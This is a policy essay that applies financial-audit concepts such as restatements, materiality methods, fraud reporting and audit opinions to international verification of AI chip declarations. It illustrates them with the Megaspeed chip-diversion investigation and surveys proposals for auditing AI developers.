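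Much of the offense a government takes at being checked comes from being singled out. Auditors send confirmation requests to a company's customers every year, and few customers conclude that the auditor suspects fraud. If an inspectorate writes to every supplier, tests randomly chosen chips at every large site, and makes some unannounced visits in every country, no government can take any of these steps as an accusation. The inspectorate would have to treat friendly countries the same way, or the checks would no longer look routine.

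Neutrality also has an advantage over presumptive doubt, because an honest operator can satisfy a neutral inspector with reasonably good evidence, while the doubting inspector in the earlier calculation needs evidence nine times as hard to fake. A data center that does classified work may have no acceptable way to provide such evidence. A neutral inspectorate can still insist on strong evidence wherever a hidden stock could be material, and refuse photographs when it could have sent a person.

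Some declarants will be uncooperative even when inspectors are polite. The IAASB describes a case in which managers impose deadlines and withhold help while an audit team tries to resolve a contentious issue. The partner in charge treats this as a possible sign of concealment, assigns more experienced staff to deal with the managers, and informs the people who oversee those managers. An inspectorate could likewise assign a senior inspector before making a diplomatic complaint.

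The auditor should also tell operators when it has closed a question. An operator that hands over 400 shipping records and never hears whether they resolved the question has little reason to cooperate as fully next year.

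## Restatements and corrected declarations

When an auditor's questions show that a published figure is wrong, the company has to tell the people who relied on it. Accounting rules determine whether the company must restate its earlier accounts, can correct the figure in its next report, or can leave the old figure unchanged because nobody made a mistake.

### Errors and new estimates

According to Munter's summary, ASC 250, the US standard on corrections, limits errors in past accounts to three causes: mathematical mistakes, misapplied accounting rules, and the oversight or misuse of facts that existed when the company prepared the accounts. An estimate that turns out to be wrong because of later information isn't an error. The company uses a better estimate from then on and doesn't change its old accounts.

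Suppose an operator declares 20,000 chips but leaves out 800 that arrived a month before the reporting date, because a clerk never opened the delivery file. The file existed at the time, so this is an error, and the operator has to correct the old declaration.

Suppose the agreement lets operators deduct failed chips. The operator can't test every chip without stopping work, so it uses the manufacturer's failure rate of 3 percent and deducts 600 chips. A year later, a full test shows that the actual rate was 5 percent. If 3 percent was the best figure available when the operator signed, the change to 5 percent is a new estimate and last year's declaration stands. If the operator already had test results showing 5 percent, it made an error.

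Under the international standard, IAS 8, it is also an error to fail to use information that managers could reasonably have been expected to obtain. An operator that never asked for the manufacturer's updated failure rate might therefore have made an error, even if nobody there had seen it.

An operator has a reason to call an error a new estimate, because a new estimate doesn't require it to admit that its earlier declaration was wrong. Inspectors should ask for the data behind the change and check when the operator first had it. They should also be wary when an operator attributes a change to a new method. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) includes a reminder that switching from an unacceptable accounting method to an acceptable one is the correction of an error. Likewise, an operator that has been counting each two-chip circuit board as one chip is correcting an error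 when it starts counting both chips.

### Reissuing and revising

US companies correct errors in three ways, depending on which years the error is material to.

| Correction | When a company uses it | What happens to the old figures |
|---|---|---|
| Reissue ("Big R" restatement) | The error was material to the earlier accounts | The company warns investors not to rely on them and restates them |
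| Revision ("little r" restatement) | The error was immaterial to the earlier accounts, but leaving it or correcting it all at once would be material to this year's | The company changes them where they appear for comparison in its next report |
| Catch-up adjustment | The error is immaterial to every year | They stay as they were, and this year's accounts absorb the whole correction |

A catch-up adjustment corrects an earlier year's error by changing the current year's profit. Acito and colleagues describe how the food company Sara Lee corrected errors in its 2008 accounts by taking $12 million off its 2009 earnings. A revision would have left the 2009 earnings unchanged. When the SEC's staff asked why the errors were immaterial, the company sent 13 pages of analysis showing that they exceeded 5 percent of net income in several periods. The staff didn't pursue the matter.

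Revisions are easy to miss. Acito and colleagues sampled ten revisions a year and found 83 percent of companies put no label on the changed columns, while only 7 percent used the word "restated". A compute inspectorate should require a label on every corrected figure, since a rival government that compares two declarations will notice the change anyway and may suspect someone tried to hide it.

Ideagen's *Financial restatements report* counts 391 restatements in 2025, the second-lowest number in 20 years, down from 477 in 2024. According to *Surge In Public Company Accounting Errors Puts Spotlight On Complexity* (2025), which cites Ideagen's data, about 140 US companies had to withdraw and reissue their accounts in 2024, the most in nine years. If each company did so once, the other 337 restatements that year, about 70 percent, were revisions.

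That share has varied considerably. Munter reports that revisions rose from about 35 percent of restatements in 2005 to nearly 76 percent in 2020. But Mayer Brown's *CAQ report on financial statement restatement trends*, which summarizes a study of 2013 to 2022, shows that reissues fell from 28 to 18 percent of the total over the first seven years, then rose to 38 percent in 2022.

Part of the disruption came from SPACs, shell companies that raise money to buy another business. In 2021 the SEC issued guidance on how they should account for warrants, which are rights to buy shares later, and more than 1,000 SPAC-related restatements followed that year. By 2025 there were only 13. The 2021 restatements came mostly from many companies misreading the same rule, so a count of restatements is a poor measure of dishonesty.

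### An error that grows every year

Suppose a state adds 20,000 chips a year but declares only 18,000 of them, so its declaration falls 2,000 chips further short each year. Suppose also that the parties treat a misstatement of more than 5,000 chips as material.

| Year | True total | Declared total | Error by the yearly method | Error by the cumulative method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 98,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
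| 2 | 120,000 | 116,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 140,000 | 134,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 152,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 180,000 | 170,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The yearly method, which accountants call "rollover", counts only the error that arose in the current year. It finds 2,000 chips each year, so it would never reach the threshold. The cumulative method, or "iron curtain", counts the whole error in the year-end total. It passes the threshold in year three and finds 10,000 missing chips in year five.

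Before 2006, US companies generally used one method or the other, and some that had used the yearly method proposed leaving the accumulated error in their accounts forever. The SEC's 2006 bulletin therefore requires companies to use both methods and to correct the error if either result is material.

Correcting the total creates a second problem. If the state simply declares the correct figure of 180,000 chips in year five, after declaring 152,000 the year before, the other parties will think it added 28,000 chips in a year, when it added 20,000. The extra 8,000 is above the threshold, and a rival might take it for a sudden build-up.

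The state therefore has to correct the earlier years. The errors in years three and four were material, so it should reissue those declarations. The errors in years one and two were below the threshold, so it can revise those figures in the year-five declaration. SEC staff require this kind of revision when removing an old error would materially distort the current year, even if the error was immaterial to each earlier year.

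The yearly method is still useful because it can catch errors that the cumulative method misses. Suppose one declaration includes 4,000 chips that arrived just after the reporting date, and the next leaves out 3,000 that arrived just before it. Each error is within the threshold, but together they understate the growth between the declarations by 7,000 chips. Enforcing an agreement that limits how many chips a state may add each year would require catching that understatement.

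### What a restatement costs

A company that reissues its accounts can expect lawsuits, closer attention from regulators and a lower share price. It also has to reconsider whether its internal controls work. Its executives may have to give back part of their pay.

Under SEC Rule 10D-1, listed companies must recover bonuses that executives earned on figures the company later restated. The rule covers the three years before the restatement. The National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) explains that it applies to both reissues and revisions, whether the cause was misconduct or a mistake. If the furniture maker's chief executive gets a bonus of 1 percent of pre-tax profit, and the company later corrects that profit from $20 million to $18.5 million, she must return $15,000 of her $200,000, even if a warehouse clerk made the mistake.

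Companies have rarely had to use the rule. In 2025, 235 companies marked their annual reports as containing an error correction, and 90 of them indicated that they had analyzed whether to recover pay. Companies invoked their recovery policies in eight cases, up from two in 2024. Presumably most corrections don't change a figure that an executive's bonus depended on.

In March 2022, before the SEC adopted the rule, Munter warned that the prospect of lost pay, reputational harm, litigation and a falling share price could bias a company's judgment of whether an error is material. Munter's staff had seen analyses that seemed to start from the conclusion that an error was immaterial. Munter was not persuaded by companies that argued that investors don't use old accounts, or by those that argued that an error couldn't be material because many competitors had made it too.

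The rising share of revisions up to 2020 fits this warning, but it could also mean that better internal controls are catching errors while they are still small, as the study summarized by Mayer Brown suggests. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the counts alone. Munter's staff were describing companies they had dealt with, so their account is decent evidence that biased analyses exist, but it doesn't show how common they are.

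Rule 10D-1 removes one reason to prefer a revision to a reissue, because executives lose the same pay in both cases. Trotter argues in *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful* that the SEC went beyond the statute by including immaterial errors, since Congress required recovery only after material noncompliance. But a rule that covered only reissues would give executives a financial stake in calling errors immaterial. They still have some incentive to call an error too small even for a revision, because catch-up adjustments don't trigger the rule.

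A chip agreement could copy the principle of taking back any gain from a false number. In the earlier example, a state kept 4,000 extra chips after the cuts because it had overstated its baseline. The agreement could require the state to give up those chips, whatever the cause of the overstatement.

### How investors react

Investors respond much more strongly to signs of fraud than to honest mistakes. The 2008 study that sorted restatements into errors and irregularities found that share prices fell 2 percent for errors and 14 percent for irregularities. For a company worth $1 billion, the difference is $120 million, so managers have a strong reason to describe an irregularity as an error.

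Palmrose, Richardson and Scholz (2004) had earlier found a similar pattern in 403 restatements announced from 1995 to 1999. Share prices fell by about 9 percent on average over two days, and fell further when the restatement involved fraud, lowered reported income or affected more accounts.

The size of the correction explains only part of these losses. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied companies that the SEC had pursued for misrepresentation and found that, for every dollar of inflated market value, a company lost that dollar and about three more when the news came out. Most of the additional loss came from damage to the company's reputation. A buyer who learns that a company invented its sales figures has reason to discount its inventory figures too.

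Governments would probably react to a rival's corrections in the same way, quickly forgiving a software fault but doubting the whole list if they decided that the rival had hidden chips. A correction therefore needs enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the original mistake was accidental or deliberate.

### What a corrected declaration should contain

When the SEC's staff introduced the two-method rule, they let companies that had properly used a single method correct their old errors once, without restating earlier years. In exchange, they had to disclose the nature and amount of each error, when and how it arose, and that they had previously considered it immaterial. A chip agreement could require nearly the same disclosures for every corrected declaration.

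Suppose the 10,000 chips in the five-year example were missing because of a fault in an operator's inventory software, which could not read delivery files from the operator's second supplier.

| Question | The operator's answer | How inspectors could test it |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | It added 10,000 serial numbers, with the hall and rack for each | Visit a random sample of the racks |
| Since when? | The first missed delivery was in March of year one | Compare the date with the second supplier's ledger |
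| Why? | The software skipped the supplier's files without a warning | Run an old file through the old software and see whether it fails |
| How did someone find it? | A technician scanned a chip that wasn't on the list | Read the technician's original message and check its date |
| Are other periods or sites affected? | All five declarations are wrong, but no other site has the fault | Sample deliveries at the other sites |

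The last question is the easiest to answer too soon. The Irish Times' *Icon says revenue accounting issues extended into 2025* (2026) describes a case at Icon, an Irish company that runs clinical trials. Its board's audit committee began investigating its accounting in October 2025, after managers raised concerns, and the company disclosed the investigation the following February. By late April it had reported that the problems continued into 2025. An operator that finds a fault in March may not know by April how far it extends, so it should be able to answer "not yet known" and give a date for the full answer, rather than wait for a complete account before telling anyone.

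Inspectors should also ask how large the error could have become. Munter writes of companies' internal controls that the error that occurred is only a starting point for judging how serious the weakness is. The software dropped 10,000 chips over five years, but it would have missed 60,000 more in year six if the operator had planned to buy that many from the second supplier. The inspectorate should therefore test the repaired software before the next declaration, even if the operator has already corrected the list.

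The old declaration should stay on file next to the new one. Otherwise inspectors couldn't tell whether a list with no visible mistakes had always been accurate or had needed twelve corrections. If the error was material, the operator should notify the other parties within days rather than at the next annual filing, since they may be basing decisions on the old number.

### Prompt corrections and late ones

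If every correction brings a penalty, an operator that finds an honest mistake may keep quiet and hope nobody else notices. An operator that corrects a mistake promptly should therefore have to do little more than file the correction and give back any advantage it gained. But a cheat can exploit this leniency by filing a correction once it expects someone to discover the missing chips.

Suppose an operator has 5,000 unlisted chips in a declared hall. The inspectorate visits a fifth of all halls each year, chosen at random, and gives a month's notice. If corrections during that month are penalty-free, the operator can leave the chips off the list until its hall is chosen and then report a clerical mistake. It has about a one in three chance (0.8^5) of keeping them secret for five years, and faces no penalty if its hall is chosen sooner.

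If leniency instead ends when the inspectorate chooses the halls, the operator can no longer wait for the notice before correcting its declaration. If a visit has a 95 percent chance of finding the chips, the operator has a 19 percent chance of being caught each year (0.2 × 0.95) and a 65 percent chance over five years.

The inspectorate could set a yearly deadline for penalty-free corrections, say January 31, and randomly select the halls to inspect on February 1. Nobody would know before the deadline which halls will be selected, so an operator that wants to be safe would have to correct its declarations for all of them. Operators that discover a mistake later in the year could still report it without penalty if inspectors hadn't yet selected that hall or started asking about those chips.

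Tax authorities have the same problem with hidden income. Under the US Internal Revenue Service's voluntary disclosure practice, a taxpayer's disclosure counts as timely only if it arrives before the agency has started an examination or received information from a third party, such as an informant. A chip inspectorate could similarly treat a correction as timely only if it arrives before any related tip. It would need to record the time of each tip securely so that it could later show whether the tip or the correction came first.

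A strict cut-off can be unfair to honest operators, because preparing for a visit is one of the best ways to find mistakes. A clerk who scans a hall the week before inspectors arrive may find 300 chips that nobody had listed. If the inspectorate treated the omission as fraud, operators would stop checking. It would do better to accept the correction without giving credit for volunteering it, and to look at what else the operator corrected.

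An honest operator that discovers a software fault at one site will usually check its other sites for it, while a cheat has little reason to reveal chips at sites that nobody plans to visit. If an operator corrects its declaration only for the site on the inspection list, and inspectors then find the same omission at two others, they have good reason to suspect that the planned visit, rather than the discovery of a fault, prompted the correction.

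### Corrections that all go one way

Inspectors should treat a run of upward corrections as evidence about the current declaration, whatever they conclude about intent. Suppose a state has had to correct its last five declarations upward by 1,800, 2,200, 1,900, 2,400 and 2,100 chips, an average of 2,080. Unless it has fixed the cause, the best guess is that this year's declaration is also about 2,000 chips short. The inspectorate can add that number to its own estimate without accusing anyone.

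The run should also trigger a full recount at the state's expense. A reasonable rule would start one after a second correction with the same cause, or once corrections in one direction add up to more than the working threshold. With a threshold of 4,000, the state in this example would trigger a recount by its third correction (1,800 + 2,200 + 1,900 = 5,900). Until the recount ends, inspectors should take larger samples at all the state's sites.

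People who didn't work on the earlier inspections should do the recount. PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025) reports that about 3 percent of US companies reissued their accounts each year between 2005 and 2024. Of those, 29 percent had changed auditors in the previous year, compared with 11 percent of companies generally. So about 8 percent of companies with a new auditor reissued their accounts each year (3 × 29 ÷ 11), compared with 2.4 percent of the rest.

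New auditors may find more errors because they look at old accounts with fresh eyes, but companies with messy books may also change auditors more often. The clients of the audit firm BF Borgers provide a test, because they had little choice about leaving after the SEC barred the firm from public-company auditing in May 2024. *Restatements* (Jenkins, 2025) relays Ideagen's finding that BF Borgers's former clients were associated with 41 of the restatements disclosed that year. These clients probably had more errors than most, since the firm's audits were bad enough to attract sanctions, but it took new auditors to find them.

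If many operators correct their declarations in the same direction at the same time, inspectors should check the definition for ambiguity before investigating the operators. The SPAC restatements of 2021 had a common cause, and an unclear rule on spare chips could produce a similar wave of corrections. The inspectorate could resolve this by publishing one interpretation and setting a deadline for all operators to apply it.

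Repeated corrections from one state are more worrying than a single correction, especially if each follows a question from inspectors. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and then amended its first declaration more than a dozen times. For years afterward, the organization that enforces the convention reported that it still could not consider the declaration accurate and complete. After a record like that, inspectors should rebuild the count from outside sources, starting with suppliers' ledgers, instead of asking the state to explain one gap at a time.

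## Reporting suspected fraud, and who decides that it happened

When inspectors first suspect fraud, they usually know only some of the facts. Suppose an operator declares 20,000 chips at four sites, and inspectors discover that someone at one site has altered 40 delivery notes covering 600 chips. They don't yet know who did it, whether the other sites have the same problem, or whether anyone in the government knew. Financial auditors follow a fairly settled procedure when they suspect fraud, and it doesn't include deciding who is guilty.

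### From suspicion to report

The auditor first widens her tests. In this example, the inspectors would trace every delivery that the same staff handled, get the supplier's own copies of the notes, and draw new samples at the other three sites. They should secure the evidence before telling the site manager what they suspect, because someone could move the chips or destroy the papers overnight.

She then informs someone above the people she suspects. Under PCAOB rules, she reports fraud by senior managers, and any fraud that makes the accounts materially wrong, directly to the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the audit. If a clerk altered the delivery notes, the inspectors could tell the operator's head office. If the head office ordered the changes, they would go to the ministry that files the declaration. If they suspect the ministry, they would have to report to the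 inspectorate's own governing board, which represents the other parties, because nobody above the ministry in the government is likely to be independent. The agreement should name the recipient for each case in advance, because otherwise the inspectors' choice will look like an accusation.

Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act also requires reporting outside the company, but only as a last resort:

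1. An auditor who learns of a possible illegal act determines whether it is likely to have happened. If so, she makes sure the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
2. She reports to the full board if the act materially affects the accounts, the company hasn't taken proper action in time, and she expects to modify her opinion or resign as a result.
3. The company has one business day to notify the SEC and send her a copy of the notice.
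4. If she doesn't receive the copy, she must send her report to the SEC within one more business day, even if she resigns.

The Government Accountability Office found in 2003 that the SEC had received only 29 reports under this section since the mid-1990s. The number may be low because boards usually fix the problem once they hear about it, or because auditors avoid reaching the conclusion that would require them to report.

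A chip agreement could use the same sequence, giving the declarant a few days at the third step to tell the other parties itself. It would also need to protect the inspectors. Section 10A shields auditors from private lawsuits over what they report to the SEC, and an inspector working in the country she is reporting on would also need immunity from arrest.

### Qualified and adverse opinions, and disclaimers

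The auditor also has to give an opinion on the accounts as a whole, whatever she has already reported. If she can't give a clean one, she has three alternatives under international standards. The choice depends on whether the accounts are wrong or the evidence is missing, and on whether the problem is "pervasive", which roughly means that it affects too much of the accounts for readers to set aside.

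The table applies the alternatives to a state that declares 100,000 chips under an agreement that treats 7,900 undeclared chips as material.

| Opinion | When a financial auditor gives it | Chip equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, for a misstatement | One area is materially wrong and the rest is sound | The declaration is accurate except that it omits a hall with 9,000 chips |
| Qualified, for missing evidence | She couldn't check one area, where an error could be material | The declaration is accurate except that inspectors couldn't enter one hall, listed as holding 10,000 chips |
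| Adverse | The accounts are so widely wrong that they mislead as a whole | Inspectors count 150,000 chips, with omissions at most sites |
| Disclaimer | So much evidence is missing that she can't reach a conclusion | Inspectors entered half the sites and never saw the suppliers' ledgers |

An auditor who issues any of these opinions is not alleging deceit. An adverse opinion can result from honest disorganization, and an auditor can issue a disclaimer without finding that the figures are wrong. The US Department of Defense received a disclaimer on its first department-wide audit in 2018 and on each of the next six. Its auditors could not get enough evidence about its property and inventories, among other things, but they did not conclude that the department was deceiving Congress. An inspectorate should expect some governments to be equally unable to account for their chips.

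A cheat could exploit this neutrality. A state with 40,000 undeclared chips would rather lock its data halls and receive a disclaimer than let inspectors in and receive an adverse opinion. International standards partly close this loophole, because an auditor who disclaims an opinion must still describe any material misstatement she knows about. If inspectors found 9,000 undeclared chips before the state shut them out, their report would have to include both the chips and the lockout.

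A disclaimer also needs consequences. The SEC generally doesn't accept annual accounts with an adverse opinion or a disclaimer, so a listed company has to fix the problem or risk losing its listing. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Board of Governors can refer a state to the UN Security Council after finding that the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. The Board doesn't have to find that any was diverted.

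For chips, a milder rule might be enough in most cases. If inspectors can't enter a hall, they could count it as full. A hall listed as holding 10,000 chips, but with power and cooling for 30,000, would count as 30,000 chips against the state's quota until the state let inspectors in.

### Who would judge intent between states

Within a country, the auditor reports facts, regulators investigate with powers the auditor doesn't have, and a court decides what the accused intended. Between states, an inspectorate could report the facts, but it's much less clear who would investigate further and who would decide intent.

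In nuclear safeguards, inspectors report their findings to the IAEA's board of government representatives, which decides whether a country has complied and what to do if it hasn't. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single campaign in 1990. IAEA samples indicated several campaigns, and North Korea refused to let inspectors see two sites that might have explained the difference. In April 1993 the board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

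Chemical weapons inspections separated the roles even more strictly. The fact-finding mission that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sent to Syria in 2014 could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but it had no mandate to say who. A joint body of the OPCW and the UN investigated that question from 2015 until 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal. In 2018, the OPCW's member states voted to let the organisation identify those responsible through a separate team.

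The Security Council would be a poor judge of chip declarations because the United States and China, which would have to be the main parties to any serious agreement, can both veto its decisions. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction.

A standing panel is probably the best available option. The inspectorate would present its evidence, the declarant would answer, and the panel's jurists and engineers, all from countries outside the dispute, would decide whether officials had deceived the other parties. Governments would then choose a response from a list agreed on beforehand. Large states might refuse to be bound by the panel, but even an advisory finding could influence the countries that sell them chips. While the panel was deciding, the inspectorate could still demand a correction under the clause on accurate inventories.

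### The Megaspeed investigation

The Megaspeed case shows how slowly suspicion can turn into a finding. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and rented out computing power. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether it or related companies diverted restricted hardware from its declared destination, but no court has found that any of them did.

In a joint statement on November 16, the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments promised to pursue any crime that "may have occurred".

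Singapore's police had begun their own investigation in February 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs says in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that companies under investigation bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers then went elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations. They couldn't answer this from the declarations alone, so they asked for records from the United States and the destination countries. The ministry says that the server maker Supermicro gave limited cooperation and that repeated requests to US authorities produced little help.

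In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Huang had committed any offense over the declarations. But they assessed that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to downplay her role at Megaspeed, so they gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning. Their investigation of the company and six other people remains open.

Her role also shows why inspectors shouldn't rely on official registers, since someone can resign as a director on paper and still run the business. *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (Cheong, 2026) gives November 10, 2023, as the date she left the company, but both governments describe her as its chief executive at the time of the June 2025 visit.

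The US government has since put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which bars it from buying US chips without a license. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that, in the rule, the government cited a "significant risk" of diversion but didn't say that diversion took place. Significant risk is a reasonable standard for refusing future sales, but a finding that chips were diverted in past sales would need much stronger evidence.

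| Claim | Who made it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers went somewhere other than their declared destination | Suspicion of Singapore's police | Under investigation |
| Megaspeed poses a significant risk of diversion | US export officials | Official decision about risk |
| Alice Huang knowingly misinformed investigators about her role | Singapore's police | Police assessment, followed by a warning |
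| Megaspeed takes its duties under US export law seriously | Megaspeed | The company's own statement |

Malaysia's position is closest to a disclaimer. Its trade ministry said it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate Speedmatrix, according to The Star's *Miti says it has never cleared Megaspeed or subsidiary Speedmatrix* (2026). The ministry thereby denied giving any assurance, but its statement isn't a finding against either company.

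Some of the apparent contradictions in the case may come from people describing different events. Megaspeed says it cooperated with inspections by the US Commerce Department. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on December 3 that Nvidia cut Megaspeed off after meeting resistance when it tried to examine certain units (The News International, *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says*, 2026). Both accounts could be true, because a company can let government inspectors in and still turn away its supplier. Huang could not immediately confirm that Nvidia had told the Commerce Department about its concerns.

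The dispute over the Commerce Department's conduct is harder to resolve. The New York Times reported that the department halted its investigation after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in (Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*). The joint statement, issued a week later, describes the Justice Department taking over. Commerce might have stopped its own work for that reason, but it isn't an independent source on why it stopped. The Senate committee has authorized a subpoena for the commerce secretary in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

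At the same hearing, Huang said he believed that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled. This is a notable admission from the supplier, but it was general and doesn't establish what happened to Megaspeed's chips.

### What a chip census could establish

On November 12, Megaspeed announced that it had hired a US law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and independently verify its compliance practices, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). No result appears to be public yet.

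Megaspeed has reportedly acquired more than 136,000 chips since 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*. A random sample of about 300 would probably reveal a shortfall of 1 percent, or 1,360 chips, but only if the firm draws it from a complete list of serial numbers rather than from Megaspeed's own inventory.

Nvidia's direct sales records might also be incomplete. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the date Nvidia says it cut the company off (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). The law firm would therefore also need records from server makers, distributors and customs services.

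Leases provide another check. Running 136,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each takes about 190 megawatts. Speedmatrix leased 18 megawatts from DayOne, a data-center company that is now ending the contract, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). Eighteen megawatts can power about 13,000 chips. The remaining chips would have to be in other data centers, in boxes, or with someone else, and the census should find contracts or warehouse receipts that account for them.

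Even a perfect count wouldn't show that a rack had spent six months in another country and come back. Inspectors could look for signs of such a trip in shipping papers and in records of when the machines were running.

A count also can't show who was using the chips. According to *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026), Reuters reviewed internal records that list about $13.3 billion in contracts, including deals with a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. The total includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals, so it isn't a measure of sales. The records don't show hardware reaching China or identify the end users. A chip can stay in Malaysia for its entire life while a customer in Beijing uses it remotely every day. US rules generally allowed this until recently.

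The biggest weakness is that Megaspeed hired the people doing the counting. A law firm owes loyalty to its client, and the client can usually decide whether to release the firm's report. That lack of independence would disqualify a financial auditor.

The census could still be useful if Megaspeed gave investigators the full list of serial numbers and locations and let them recheck a random sample. If they found nearly all 136,000 chips in their listed locations, large-scale smuggling of that stock would look much less likely. If 20,000 were missing, investigators would have a specific discrepancy to pursue, but they wouldn't know who moved the chips or why.

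### What proposals for AI audits take from finance

Several proposals for overseeing AI companies borrow from financial auditing, though they are mostly about the safety of AI systems, not counting chips. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, calls financial assurance an "obvious referent" for AI. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) collects ideas from public comments, such as an oversight board like the PCAOB to train auditors and handle conflicts of interest, and yearly checks of companies' internal controls over AI risk. Another suggestion would require auditors to disclose their terms of engagement and methods, which would have helped readers judge Megaspeed's census.

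NTIA rejects none of these ideas. It notes that the financial system has critics but considers it relatively effective. One of the most enthusiastic comments it quotes came from PwC, which called financial reporting the "gold standard". PwC is one of the world's largest audit firms, so it has an interest in praising the system.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of leading AI developers' safety and security claims. It too calls for a PCAOB-style "auditor of auditors". The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The paper also proposes rules to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between audit and industry jobs.

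They also depart from financial practice in wanting alternatives to the audited company paying its auditor. They would replace the yearly report with conclusions that lapse once their assumptions no longer hold, supported by continuous monitoring. This approach would suit audits of chips well, since an operator can fill a new data hall with them within weeks of an inspection.

Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance. At the highest, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company. Financial auditors don't promise that much, but it is about what rival governments would want from a compute audit. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet technically or organizationally feasible. An inspectorate set up today would therefore have to tell governments that it could miss a well-organized deception.

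In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein and colleagues (2024) compare nine auditing regimes from other industries and are more doubtful about leaving the work to private firms. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, because the information is sensitive and the risks are high. Private auditors under public oversight could handle reviews of governance and security. In an audit of chips, private firms could similarly count the racks while public inspectors handled suppliers' records and suspected fraud.

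### Objections to the model

**The audited party pays the auditor.** An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to overlook problems, and the usual safeguards only limit this incentive. In the United States, a listed company's audit committee, rather than its managers, hires the auditor, and the lead partner must rotate off the audit after five years.

The best evidence that a different arrangement works comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied 473 plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent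 less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from paying auditors centrally.

An international inspectorate could use all of these measures, with states paying fixed contributions into a common fund. A large contributor could still threaten to withhold its share, so the fund should hold at least a year's budget in advance.

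**A state controls its own records.** A government can override far more controls than a company's managers can. The best answer to this problem is to use records held abroad, such as those of a foreign chip supplier, which the government can't easily alter. But investigators may be unable to get those records. Singapore's police had the legal power to impound a passport but couldn't get the records they wanted from an American company. Exporting countries would have to promise access to suppliers' records in the agreement itself, before anyone was under suspicion.

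International law also makes allowances when one state holds all the evidence. British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice gave Britain more room to rely on circumstantial evidence because it could not investigate freely on Albanian territory, and concluded that Albania must have known about the mines. A panel judging chip declarations could do the same when only the declarant has the records. This works less well for a state that makes its own chips, because there may be little outside evidence to infer from.

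**Secrecy limits access.** A government won't let foreign inspectors move freely through a data center that runs intelligence software, but counting chips requires much less access than examining what they do. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state under a challenge inspection cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and restrict inspectors to randomly chosen rooms, provided it makes every reasonable effort to resolve the concern by other means. Inspectors could similarly read the identity of randomly chosen chips without seeing any data. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so it provides no evidence that this compromise works. Auditors may have to issue a qualified opinion on some military data halls every year.

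**There are too few declarants to compare.** Financial auditors know what ordinary mistakes look like because thousands of companies publish accounts. Suppose five states file yearly chip declarations for ten years, and inspectors, who would have caught any fraud, find none. With only 50 declarations, the true rate of fraud could still be almost 6 percent a year at 95 percent confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

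Comparing sites instead of states helps a great deal with honest errors. From a thousand sites, inspectors would soon learn how often clerks miscount and which inventory software loses records of deliveries. The comparison helps much less with a deception organized by a government, because all of that government's sites could follow the same instructions. An inspectorate would need decades to build a useful track record on this kind of fraud, and until then it would have to rely on incentives and outside evidence.

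Probably the most serious objection is that no court can compel a state to comply. Inspectors were right to be suspicious of North Korea, but it refused the inspections it was asked for in 1993, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

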